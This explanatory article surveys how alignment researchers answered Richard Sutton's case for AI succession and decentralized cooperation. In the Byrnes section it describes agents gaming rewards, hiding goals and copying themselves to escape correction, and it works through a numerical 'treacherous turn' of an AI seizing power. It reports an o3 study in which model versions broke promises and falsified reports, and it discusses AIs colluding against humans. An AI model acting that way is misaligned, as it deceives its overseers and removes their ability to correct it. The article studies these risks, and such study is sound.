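# How alignment researchers replied to Richard Sutton on AI succession and cooperation

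## What Sutton argues about succession and cooperation

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to obtain more reward. He and his colleague Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for this work, and wrote the field's standard textbook. Sutton argues that power will pass from humans to AI, that people should welcome this, and that humans and AIs should cooperate instead of living under central control. Between 2023 and 2025, alignment researchers and writers on AI risk replied to him in forum posts, on X and on podcasts.

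His views set him apart from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two earlier Canadian winners of the Turing Award, who have both signed letters warning of AI's dangers. "The doomers are out of line," Sutton said in March 2025 in BetaKit's interview *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. He most fears that AI will become the scapegoat for the world's problems. He is also still building the technology. He led DeepMind's Edmonton lab until Alphabet closed it in 2023, and then worked at Keen Technologies, John Carmack's startup. He left Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, as Constantin reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). They want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts.

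In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take by trying them, seeing what follows, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a number called the reward. The designers write the reward function, the rule that turns events into rewards. Sutton told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that he regards the function's content as arbitrary. A chess program gets its reward for winning, a squirrel perhaps for getting nuts, and animals in general for pleasure and avoiding pain. He would add a reward for understanding one's surroundings better. He also likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On that definition, a system without goals has no intelligence. So the AIs in his arguments are agents that pursue goals and learn throughout their lives.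 He does not think large language models, which learn from what people have written, are such agents.

Alignment means making an AI try to do what its designers intend, or care about human welfare for its own sake. Succession means that most power and resources pass from present-day humans to AIs or AI-augmented humans. Critics usually call Sutton's position successionism, the view that succession by AI is acceptable or desirable. The label covers a prediction, a value judgement and a political programme, and someone could accept any one and reject the others.

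### Why he expects succession

Sutton gave Patel the prediction as an argument with four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

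Sutton broke off partway through the first premise, before saying what a dominant authority might be able to arrange, but the premise's role in the argument seems clear. If humanity had a single will, it could decide not to build superintelligence, or to build it and keep it from power. Without one, somebody will go ahead. Under the second and third premises, superintelligence is then built, and under the fourth, it gains power. McCarthy's definition makes that last step seem natural, since a more intelligent agent is by definition better at achieving its goals, and resources help with most goals.

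Sutton's argument for succession does not depend on how soon advanced AI arrives. He told BetaKit that there was a one in four chance of human-like intelligence by 2030 and an even chance by 2040. At the National University of Singapore in June 2025, he said that superintelligent agents would take several decades, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

The conclusion covers "augmented humans" as well as AIs, so a world run by people with heavily modified minds would fulfil the prediction just as a world run by machines would. Sutton has long counted such people as successors. Turing Post quotes him naming technologically enhanced humans as the first successors and AIs as the next, and adding that nobody needs to see this as bad. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton said at a 2023 conference in Toronto that people will inevitably augment themselves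 with technology.

The four premises also leave open whether succession will go well. Sutton told Patel that the possibilities include good, less good and bad outcomes, and that he was trying to be realistic about the current situation before asking how people should feel about it.

### Why he thinks people should welcome it

To explain how people should feel, Sutton starts with human goals. He says humans have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, and that finding out what intelligence is would be a great success for the sciences and the humanities. He then asks his listener to take the point of view of the universe.

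Sutton told Patel that the important change is from replication to design. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding what they copy. Two parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Buildings and machines exist because somebody understood them well enough to design them, and people who understand a thing can change it in more ways and at different speeds than reproduction allows. Until now, designed things have not been intelligent. AI would be a designed thing that can itself design, so later AIs might come entirely from earlier ones, without replication. Sutton counts this among the four great stages of the universe: dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets can give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He thinks humans should be proud of their part in it.

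Pride makes more sense if the new entities are in some way ours, and Sutton says that seeing them that way is a choice. People can regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or they can decide that AIs are not "us" and be horrified. He admits that "choice" is an odd word for this, given how strongly people hold their views, and says he enjoys the contradiction. On the offspring view, what matters about humanity could carry on in something that is not biologically human. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Jacobin magazine's cover story of January 2024, he told the journalist Garrison Lovely that human understanding and consciousness could continue without "meat humans".

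He also has a low opinion of the present order, which succession would replace. He told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states, and that even as a citizen he often feels that states are out of control. He is open to change because he thinks the present is "pretty bad", whereas someone who thinks it is very good will be suspicious of change. He allowed that humanity may be the best thing there has been so far, but said its track record is not especially good.

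Sutton concludes from this that people should care about the future and try to make it good, but without feeling entitled because they were here first. They have much more control over their own lives and families than over the universe, and he finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way, since others will want something different and conflict will follow. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values as parents do with children, Sutton first asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. He then went along with the idea of teaching general principles, but added, as "a very important point", that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. He did not say how anyone would ensure this, and he expects the children to come up with values that seem strange to their parents in any case.

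Sutton's confidence that succession will turn out well seems to vary with the occasion. He allowed for bad outcomes in the Patel interview, but three months earlier, in Singapore, NUS recorded him describing the result as an "unalloyed good" for the world.

### Cooperation with no one in charge

Sutton's political argument concerns the time when humans and capable AIs live side by side. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA, Sutton (2026) writes that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people". He argues that in both cases people should avoid centralized control based on fear and seek decentralized cooperation.

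Sutton uses "decentralized cooperation" to mean agents with different goals working together for mutual benefit, with nobody in charge of all of them. In a speech in Shanghai in September 2025, he offered it as the more robust alternative to a common purpose, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). His model is the market, and in a talk summarised by yfgit2012, he said economies work well when people differ in their goals and abilities. Two traders can both gain from a trade because they want different things.

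Centralized control is the opposite, with one set of goals or limits for everyone. Sutton uses the term very broadly, to cover policies that most people would consider quite different. At a conference in Edmonton in May 2025, his examples were calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power, which he compared to speech restrictions and tariffs (Hemmadi, 2025, *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*). In Singapore, he told an audience at NUS that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control".

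He objects to such control because central authorities may take too much power, abuse it and become authoritarian, or may simply make everyday life harder. He also argues that control damages cooperation, which he calls "the source of all that is good in the world", by dividing parties who could have lived together in peace. He attributes the demand for control to fear, and said in Shanghai that organisations and people who profit from this fear have stirred up some of it.

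At a forum in Heidelberg in September 2025, Sutton asked journalists who would do the controlling. He said it would be some government, perhaps the American one, perhaps Donald Trump. BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025) also reports that he would prefer a world with no dominant force. He thinks nations already live this way, since none of them dominates all the others, and he compared the society he wants to a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none wins outright. Whenever one entity gains dominant control, he said, dystopia follows. He described his views as libertarian, strongly opposed a United Nations framework for artificial general intelligence, and thought it far too early to regulate.

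Sutton includes AIs in this picture as participants. He had set out that part in Toronto in 2023, starting from the alignment question of whose values an AI should have and who gets to decide. According to Rifat, he found it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. People live together with different goals and without perfect agreement, and he thought AIs could join them on the same terms, in some contexts more as citizens than as tools. He thought keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and might also be unwise, cautioning that AIs held in an inferior position could eventually assert themselves as successors.

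He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, which should not have this freedom, so he does not object to designers fixing the goals of many AI systems. His claim concerns advanced agents, and Rifat's account gives no rule for deciding when a system has become one.

Sutton argues that whether such an agent cooperates depends on its circumstances. According to NUS, he said in Singapore that people should change the world AIs live in rather than the AIs themselves. He said that people who grow up where cooperation is not rational will not cooperate, and he wants a world in which an AI finds cooperation natural. He also expects there to be many AIs. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he predicted a single design but many minds, and Javed added that no one system could learn everything because the world is too big. Sutton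 sees another obstacle to one ever-growing central mind. He told Patel that an AI that sends out copies of itself and later absorbs what they have learned might also take in viruses or hidden goals, and lose its own mind.

Sutton's own institutions partly follow the same politics. The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023, gives its research away so that no country can control it. He has said he would not work on military AI.

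### From 2015 to 2026

Sutton's earliest and bluntest statement comes from a 2015 talk, which Lovely quotes. He asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills everyone, and then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were "not the final form of intelligent life". In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Lovely's post *My Cover Story in Jacobin* also includes both 2023 remarks. According to a post on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Sutton gave his 2023 speech on the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

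The podcast host Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton on 9 August 2024 for a series on worthy successors to humanity (*Richard Sutton*, 2024). The episode was titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", and Sutton told the journalists in Heidelberg much the same a year later. The cooperation argument became more prominent in 2025, in his talks in Edmonton in May, Singapore in June, and Shanghai and Heidelberg in September, the month of the Patel interview.

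In 2026 Sutton's tone was milder, but his position was much the same. The UCLA abstract from February still presents AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development. Asked on the Sequoia podcast whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, he said he did not think so at all, and that the world would become more interesting for them. In Shanghai on 17 July, he criticised both hype and panic about AI and called for multilateral cooperation, according to Yicai's *理查德·萨顿：经验驱动是下一代AI核心路线* (2026). In an interview two days later, he spoke of raising robots with care until they can join human society and serve it (金, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, 2026).

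Those who replied directly to Sutton include Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who publishes on the forum LessWrong; Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates; Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI; and Patel, who raised his objections during the interview.

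## Whether a more capable agent with different values would keep cooperating

Sutton takes the market as his model of cooperation, but someone might keep cooperating for either of two reasons. A shopkeeper who is polite to customers for the money cooperates instrumentally, because cooperation serves his other goals. A parent who feeds a child cares intrinsically, because the child's welfare matters to the parent for its own sake. The two can look alike from the outside for years, until cooperation no longer serves the person's other goals.

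Byrnes (2025) gives the most detailed technical reply to Sutton. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that the AIs Sutton expects would cooperate only as the shopkeeper does, and that nobody yet knows how to make such agents care about people. Byrnes works full-time on this problem and agrees with Sutton that powerful AI will come from reinforcement learning agents more than from language models. He criticizes a plan for the agents' motives in a book chapter that Sutton wrote with David Silver of DeepMind, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo.

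### The reward scheme and the fitness example

In their chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton begin by criticizing the training of AI on human ratings. They argue that an expert who rates an answer before anyone has tried it will mark down good ideas the expert does not understand, so the AI cannot get far beyond its raters. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened in the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profits, or a person's report that a cake tasted good.

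An agent that pursued a single such signal would not do whatever its user asked, so Silver and Sutton add a way to steer it. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs one number, the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might compute the reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network over time, so that it can "identify and correct any misalignment". Silver and Sutton present this as a sketch of one approach that may work, and say there may be others.

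Byrnes asks what an agent would do if it became extremely good at raising that number. It could force the user to do cardio forever under threat of death, and stop the user from switching it off. It could move the step tracker from the user's wrist to a paint shaker, or drug the user to sleep. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could copy itself, earn or steal a lot of money, and bribe the examiner. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that the agent does what the reward function rewards instead of what the designers wanted. This already happens on a small scale. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an AI scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course.

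On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver defended something like using the user's satisfaction reports as a remedy. He said that if an AI's overall goal is human well-being, it will notice people's distress when it starts making too many paperclips, and change course before it has paved the world with them. He added that he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the agent can also raise its score by forcing people to report that they are happy, or by altering them so that they give off happier signals. He takes the adjustable network to be a device for choosing among many possible reward functions, though he admits that the description is vague and he may have misread it. Choosing well among those functions does not help if they all reward something dangerous.

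### Why correction stops working

While an agent is weak, as a fitness app is, it cannot imprison anyone, and giving good advice is mostly the best way for it to earn reward. Its designers can also catch it when it cheats. They then switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop", and thinks it works well and will keep working for a while. In a comment under the post, he predicted that companies would fix the dishonesty of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, without any new ideas.

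He expects the loop to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects its designers to edit it if they learn its goals has a reason to hide those goals, gather resources, and copy itself somewhere the designers cannot reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it a "treacherous turn" when an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to succeed. The AI doesn't have to hate humans or change its goals to do this, because the same goals that gave it a reason to cooperate early on give it a reason to betray them later.

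Clumsy early attempts at deception might give designers a warning, but Byrnes fears that they would train away the visible symptoms, believe they had solved the problem, and carry on.

A reasonable objection is that an agent that gets bad feedback whenever it cheats might come to dislike cheating, and still dislike it when it is strong enough to get away with it. Byrnes himself mentions people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. In reinforcement learning terms, they act on their value function, a learned estimate of which plans are good, rather than their reward function.

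But Byrnes sees the example as a reason to worry, because it means that an agent can end up with values its designers did not write down and then defend those values against the designers. Some alcoholics, for instance, take a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. Byrnes grants that such unintended values might happen to cancel out the specification gaming, but thinks this unlikely. Sutton's preference for agents that learn throughout their lives further weakens the objection, because later rewards could wear away any scruples an agent picked up early.

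Byrnes also considers giving the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. This would reduce its incentive to take over anything, but it would also remove the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton see as a main attraction of their agents. Byrnes agrees with them that real general intelligence probably needs such planning.

### Why understanding people is not enough

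Byrnes thinks an agent that lives among people could learn what they want without coming to want it too, and that people intuitively expect otherwise because they are human. If you see a man called Ahmed join a queue and come away with ice cream, you learn what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but you have no reason to queue unless you already like ice cream. Most people feel a further pull to join in, because the human brain's reward function makes it rewarding in itself to fit in with others, especially others they admire. Without that pull, an agent would treat what it knows about other minds only as useful information, as a hunter does when working out what an animal will do next.

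An agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations need not cooperate in the other 5%. This is a problem for Sutton's advice to change the world AIs live in rather than the AIs themselves, because a world that rewards cooperation gives every agent a reason to cooperate only while doing so benefits it. Children who grow up among trustworthy people often become trustworthy even when it is against their interests, but they start with social drives that Byrnes does not find in the proposed reward scheme. He thinks a reward function that produces real compassion probably exists, since something in the human brain produces it, but neither he nor anyone else knows how that part of the brain works.

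Byrnes makes a partial exception for language models, because they learn by predicting human text and so directly pick up human habits of speech and conduct, including kindness. An agent that learns by trial and error does not pick up kindness in this way from watching people be kind. Byrnes's argument is therefore much weaker if superintelligence develops from language models. Sutton can hardly raise this objection, because he thinks language models are the wrong approach.

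By 25 April 2025, the day after the post appeared, Sutton had replied on X, and Byrnes had answered him there in a thread.

### Europeans, pets and retired parents

In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people already believe that AIs, which "don't even exist yet", will be terrible and refuse to cooperate. Byrnes answers with the example of the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could have become richer by trading with Native Americans, but they became richer still by killing or enslaving them and taking their property. Many Native Americans helped the newcomers and made alliances with them, and the Europeans later broke the treaties. Byrnes says that, in hindsight, Native Americans should have worried and worked together to prevent what was coming.

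Two years earlier, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had drawn the opposite lesson from history at the Toronto conference where Sutton spoke about AIs as citizens. He said that people who warn that smarter beings will exterminate less smart ones forget that "there's virtually zero instances of that in the historical record". Rifat reports that Sutton agreed and added that he aimed to find approaches that avoid dominance.

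Both men can be right about the Americas because they are talking about different things. The Europeans conquered with guns, ships and diseases, not greater intelligence, so the conquest is not an example of the pattern Agüera y Arcas had in mind. But it does show what can happen between groups of very unequal power, even when both are human and profitable trade is available. His claim also covers only extermination, and people can lose their land and freedom without dying out. Humans have wiped out several less intelligent species, including Steller's sea cow, usually through hunting or carelessness rather than a plan to exterminate them.

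Byrnes uses a second comparison to show how unequal power can be harmless. Working-age adults could band together, kill their pets and their frail retired parents, and take their parents' things, but they don't want to, because they like having their pets and parents around. Byrnes thinks AIs could likewise surpass humans at everything and still make the world good for humans, if the AIs care about them.

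Elderly parents are an imperfect example of people caring for the weak, because laws also protect them, and most adults want those laws kept because they expect to be old one day. Pets are a better example, since a dog can't vote or sue. Human care for weaker creatures is real, but it is very selective, and people who love dogs also eat pigs. It therefore matters a great deal whom an AI would care about.

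### An illustration with numbers

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between the two kinds of cooperation. Suppose an AI values everything it will ever get from continuing to cooperate with humans at 60. It could instead try to seize what humans have, but it would be left with 0 if it failed.

If a successful seizure is worth 50, the AI always cooperates, because even certain victory would leave it worse off than cooperating. This is true whether or not the AI cares about anybody.

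If a successful attack is worth 120 and has probability *p*, attempting it is worth 120*p* on average, which exceeds the 60 from cooperating once *p* is above one half. The AI therefore cooperates when its chance of success is 40% and attacks when it is 60%, with the same values in both cases. In this simple example of the treacherous turn, an observer who had watched the AI behave perfectly at 40% would have learned very little about what it would do at 60%.

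Finally, suppose the AI also counts the harm that a successful seizure does to humans as a loss of 80 to itself. Even a seizure that is certain to work is then worth only 120 − 80 = 40, so the AI cooperates again however strong it gets. If it counted the harm as a loss of only 40, success would be worth 80, and the AI would attack once its chance of success passed 75%. In this example, the loss has to be more than 60 for the AI to cooperate at every level of power.

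### Why comparative advantage does not settle it

Comparative advantage, which Shapira discusses as Ricardo's law in *Dr Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, is a well-known reason in economics to expect trade even between very unequal parties. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, as long as they differ in what they must give up to make each thing.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 10 designs or 10 machines, and a person can produce 1 design or 5 machines. The AI gives up one design for each machine it builds, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. If they trade at half a design per machine, the AI gets the person's 5 machines for 2.5 designs, instead of giving up 5 designs to build them itself. The person ends the hour with 2.5 designs instead of 1. Both are better off, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

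The theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone, and assumes that the person keeps their land, food and electricity. If the AI can take those and use them to run a copy of itself, the copy will make 10 machines an hour and share the AI's goals. The AI then does better by taking than by trading, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice. It also doesn't guarantee that the person will earn enough to live on.

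Humans also make demands that are expensive for a machine economy to meet. Byrnes remarks that AIs could relax pollution standards if no humans were left to breathe the air.

### The best case for Sutton

An AI would turn on humans as Byrnes fears only if it lacked intrinsic care for them, had a good chance of winning at some point, and valued winning more than peace. Sutton's side has its best arguments against the third condition, and some against the second.

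One argument for continued cooperation is that humans and AIs will deal with each other repeatedly. A trader who cheats a partner once gains a little and loses all the later business, so in a long relationship both sides benefit from honesty even if they dislike each other. For small betrayals, this convincingly challenges the premise that betrayal is worth more than peace, because the victim is still there afterwards and can refuse to trade. After a complete seizure, nobody is left to refuse, and the AI already has what it would have traded for.

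Conflict also destroys factories and power lines that the winner would have wanted, and it may destroy the loser. In the illustration, if war ruined more than half of the 120, seizure would never be worthwhile. If failure left the AI at -60 instead of 0, it would need a two-in-three chance of success before attacking. The damage from conflict therefore challenges the premise that the AI would gain by winning, and uncertainty about the outcome challenges the premise that it would ever consider its chances good enough. Either could deter an AI that isn't kind. But Byrnes expects machines "far more competent, experienced, fast, and numerous than humans", and a takeover by such machines might do little damage and carry little risk.

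In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They do not assume that AIs will share human goals. They argue that an AI has little to lose by fighting if people can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. If peace were worth only 12 to the AI in the illustration, it would attack at a one-in-ten chance of success. If secure property and enforceable contracts raised the value of peace to 90, it would wait for a three-in-four chance. The proposal would make peace more valuable, which challenges the premise that winning beats peace. It fits closely with Sutton's idea of AIs as citizens.

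Rights of this kind depend on someone able to enforce them against both sides. The treaties in Byrnes's example were also contracts, and the stronger party broke them when it no longer needed them. Other AIs might enforce these rights, which is a question about decentralization. Without such AIs, a human-run court protects humans only while it can make an AI obey. The proposal could therefore make the early decades much safer, which would be very valuable, without making the peace permanent.

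All three arguments are reasons why the AI would benefit more from cooperating. Byrnes never denied that a selfish agent cooperates when it benefits from doing so, and none of the arguments is a reason to doubt the premise that the AI doesn't care about others.

### Evidence from OpenAI's o3

Researchers can't yet test a superintelligence, but they can test whether an existing model behaves well because it was asked to or because it expects good behaviour to earn a high score. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this on unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

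Normally the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model trying to please either one behaves the same way. The researchers separated the two motives by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides saying that the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy behaves as its documents say the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might suspect a test.

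Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues began with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), covers four versions of a model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

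Then they turned to honesty. In one test the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of cases in which it broke its word:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

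The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as afterward, so the 87% mostly reflected behavior it already had. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

Sutton could find some encouragement in the last column. When the late version believed that honesty was to its advantage, it almost always kept its word, which is roughly what he predicts for agents in a world where cooperation is rational. But when the same model believed that dishonesty was to its advantage, it broke its word in most cases, even though, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. More reinforcement learning had made its promise-keeping depend more on what it believed was to its advantage. Byrnes would expect this change, and it appeared in a language model, the kind of system he worries about less.

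The evidence is limited. It comes from a single training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so the results do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. However, when the researchers tested their method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party or another, it identified the right party in most cases.

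The study also leaves open why a model wants to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses approval to protect some other goal, such as by avoiding retraining. Only a model with the second motive is waiting until it can stop, since it would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect what it cares about.

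## Whether decentralization would protect humans

Sutton wants nobody in charge, so if an AI stops cooperating, something other than a central authority has to stop it. He trusts decentralization to do this, but the word can cover three different claims:

- No single human authority should control AI.
- Many AIs will keep one another in check.
- Humans will keep a share of the power among those AIs.

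Sutton argues mostly against a single authority, but avoiding one would not guarantee people the lasting share of power that would protect them. In his example of a coral reef, the species keep one another in check, but any of them can still die out. Nations, his other example, can also disappear while others maintain a balance of power. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared the others' growth, and by 1795 they had divided all of Poland among themselves to keep the balance.

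### Byrnes's third option

In a direct reply to Sutton, Byrnes says he thinks Sutton sees only two options. One is to build superintelligence as fast as possible, even though this may well lead to human extinction. The other is never to build it, which would take a permanent global totalitarian dictatorship. Byrnes calls this "an outrageously false dichotomy", because people could also try to build a superintelligence that wants to treat humans well. He asks researchers to start by proposing specific reward functions and letting others look for flaws.

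The dichotomy would also explain how Sutton can describe human extinction as a likely part of the future he hopes for and still deny arguing for it. Someone who thought those were the only two options could regard extinction as bad and the dictatorship as worse. For this reason, Byrnes considers Sutton badly mistaken but does not think he wants people dead.

Byrnes's reconstruction is a little harsh, since Sutton's stated alternative to control is cooperation, not speed. But Sutton counts even safety requirements as centralized control, which leaves few options between doing nothing and dictatorship. Most safety rules don't need a world government. Countries require crash tests for cars without deciding where anyone drives. Byrnes's own option needs even less government, because a lab can write a better reward function without asking anybody.

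But every lab able to build a dangerous agent would have to do the same. Byrnes acknowledges that developers could ignore a good technical plan, carry it out badly, or abandon it under competitive pressure. If a lab did so, either people would have to coordinate well enough to stop it, or other AIs would have to contain what it built.

### What AIs might agree among themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who has long warned of AI takeover, argued against relying on other AIs in points 34 and 35 of his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*. The blogger Peter McCluskey replied in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022). Neither was writing about Sutton. By McCluskey's account, Yudkowsky argued that having many equally strong AIs with different goals would not be enough for people to survive powerful AIs, because the AIs may cooperate so well that they act as one in their dealings with humans.

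In the ideal version of such a deal, at least for the AIs, they would read one another's code and negotiate how much of the future each will control. They would then adopt the same utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes), which would reflect the bargain.

A small example shows why this could leave humans out. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight over resources worth 100, and the war would destroy 30. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 70, so war is worth 35 to each. An even split is worth 50, so they settle. Humans with no chance of winning the war would expect 0 from it, so the AIs can keep the peace without offering them anything. If humans could still wreck resources worth 10, the AIs would do better to give them something worth less than 10 to prevent it. What humans get therefore depends on how much they can still help or harm the AIs, not on how evenly the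 AIs are matched.

The ideal deal requires AIs that can write down their goals, combine them, and prove what code they are running. McCluskey doubts that AIs will meet these requirements. He also expects AIs of roughly human intelligence to be poor at this kind of bargaining, because evolution selected humans heavily for the ability to understand other humans, and developers are unlikely to select AIs for the equivalent skill. Humans may therefore have enough negotiating power for a while to get some of their values into the bargain, though nobody can predict how long that period would last. He isn't sure how valuable it would be, and is "quite nervous" about the question.

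McCluskey was also answering *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book whose position is close to Sutton's. It predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. McCluskey objects that those checks work because politicians can collude only to a limited extent. AIs could exchange pieces of their internal representations instead of words, and might finish in seconds a negotiation that takes people days. He compares humans to cats, which are good at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care. But people also arrange to have cats spayed, through conversations that cats cannot join.

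The book, like Sutton, strongly emphasizes voluntary interaction. McCluskey asks whether the waste heat from a growing population of AIs counts as an involuntary interaction with humans. With enough AIs, the Earth could become too hot for much of the life on it, even if no AI attacked a person or broke a contract.

McCluskey sees more promise in the engineer Eric Drexler's ideas for preventing collusion. Developers would have several systems compete to propose answers and have others criticize those answers. They would give each system only the information it needs for its task, and would not let it remember earlier tasks. McCluskey thinks there is an even chance that these measures would give people enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice. He thinks the drawbacks are bearable, but that a typical software developer will not accept them unless worry about collusion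 is widespread. The limit on memory also fits badly with Sutton's plans, since an agent that learns throughout its life has to remember what happened to it.

### How humans could lose influence while every AI obeys

Yudkowsky's argument is about AIs with their own goals. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, thinks humans could slowly lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner told it. He co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which gave this process its name. The paper makes a general argument and is not a reply to Sutton.

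In an interview recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed educated, free people to become richer and stronger in war. Once AIs can work and fight more cheaply than people, he said, citizens become a burden on the state. If 30% or 40% of them have no job and plenty of time to block roads, a government that lets them do so may fall behind one that restricts civil liberties. This could happen even if no politician wanted it, because whichever party wins faces the same competitive pressure.

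Wiblin objected that people would own the AIs and so receive the profits. Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He expects life to be good for the average person at first, with most goods and services getting cheaper. He sees the danger coming later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. A family living on an acre of land would then be using resources that could run perhaps millions of digital minds, and the rest of society might come to see that as selfish.

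The aristocracy is a mixed example, because its members lost their place at the top but many still lived very comfortably, since the law protected their property. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not collect a small rent forever. His argument also depends on AIs becoming cheaper than people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Anthropic, which sells AI agents, does expect some institutions to become agent-only where agents outcompete people on speed or cost.

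Shapira made a similar but much stronger claim in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, a set of live debates from June 2026. He said that "even with aligned ASI [artificial superintelligence], the equilibrium is lethal".

Gradual disempowerment is an especially awkward problem for Sutton because the harm comes from competition that nobody controls. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes remedies that include international coordination and comprehensive regulation, which he would call centralized control. He could fairly reply that governments, which he already distrusts, carry out the repression in Duvenaud's story.

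Duvenaud's account also strengthens the case for Sutton's fear of central power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and a dictator with obedient AIs could do without them. Many people who worry about AI takeover also fear central power. McCluskey thinks that Yudkowsky and the Foresight Institute would most likely agree that trying to set up a benevolent world dictator is enormously risky. But he does not accept that dictatorship is as bad as extinction, and would much rather live under an AI that accurately reflected Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead.

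### Whether competition would produce values like ours

Someone on Sutton's side could also argue that competition will make AIs decent. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in his *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), asked what would happen if trillions of AIs competed and none of them took over. He thinks nature is evidence against the common fear that such competition would strip out every value that does not help an AI to multiply. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, yet no single type has replaced all the others. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a successful type loses some of its advantage as it becomes more common, because other types benefit more from specializing in beating it.

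Millidge explains kindness in a similar way. Groups are much stronger than individuals who fight alone, so competition favoured affection, friendship, and the anger that leads people to punish cheats. Competition might produce something similar among AIs. If somebody built an AI that wanted only paperclips, the others would have a strong reason to band together against it. Millidge points out that an AI could be more powerful than any other single AI and still be weaker than the rest combined.

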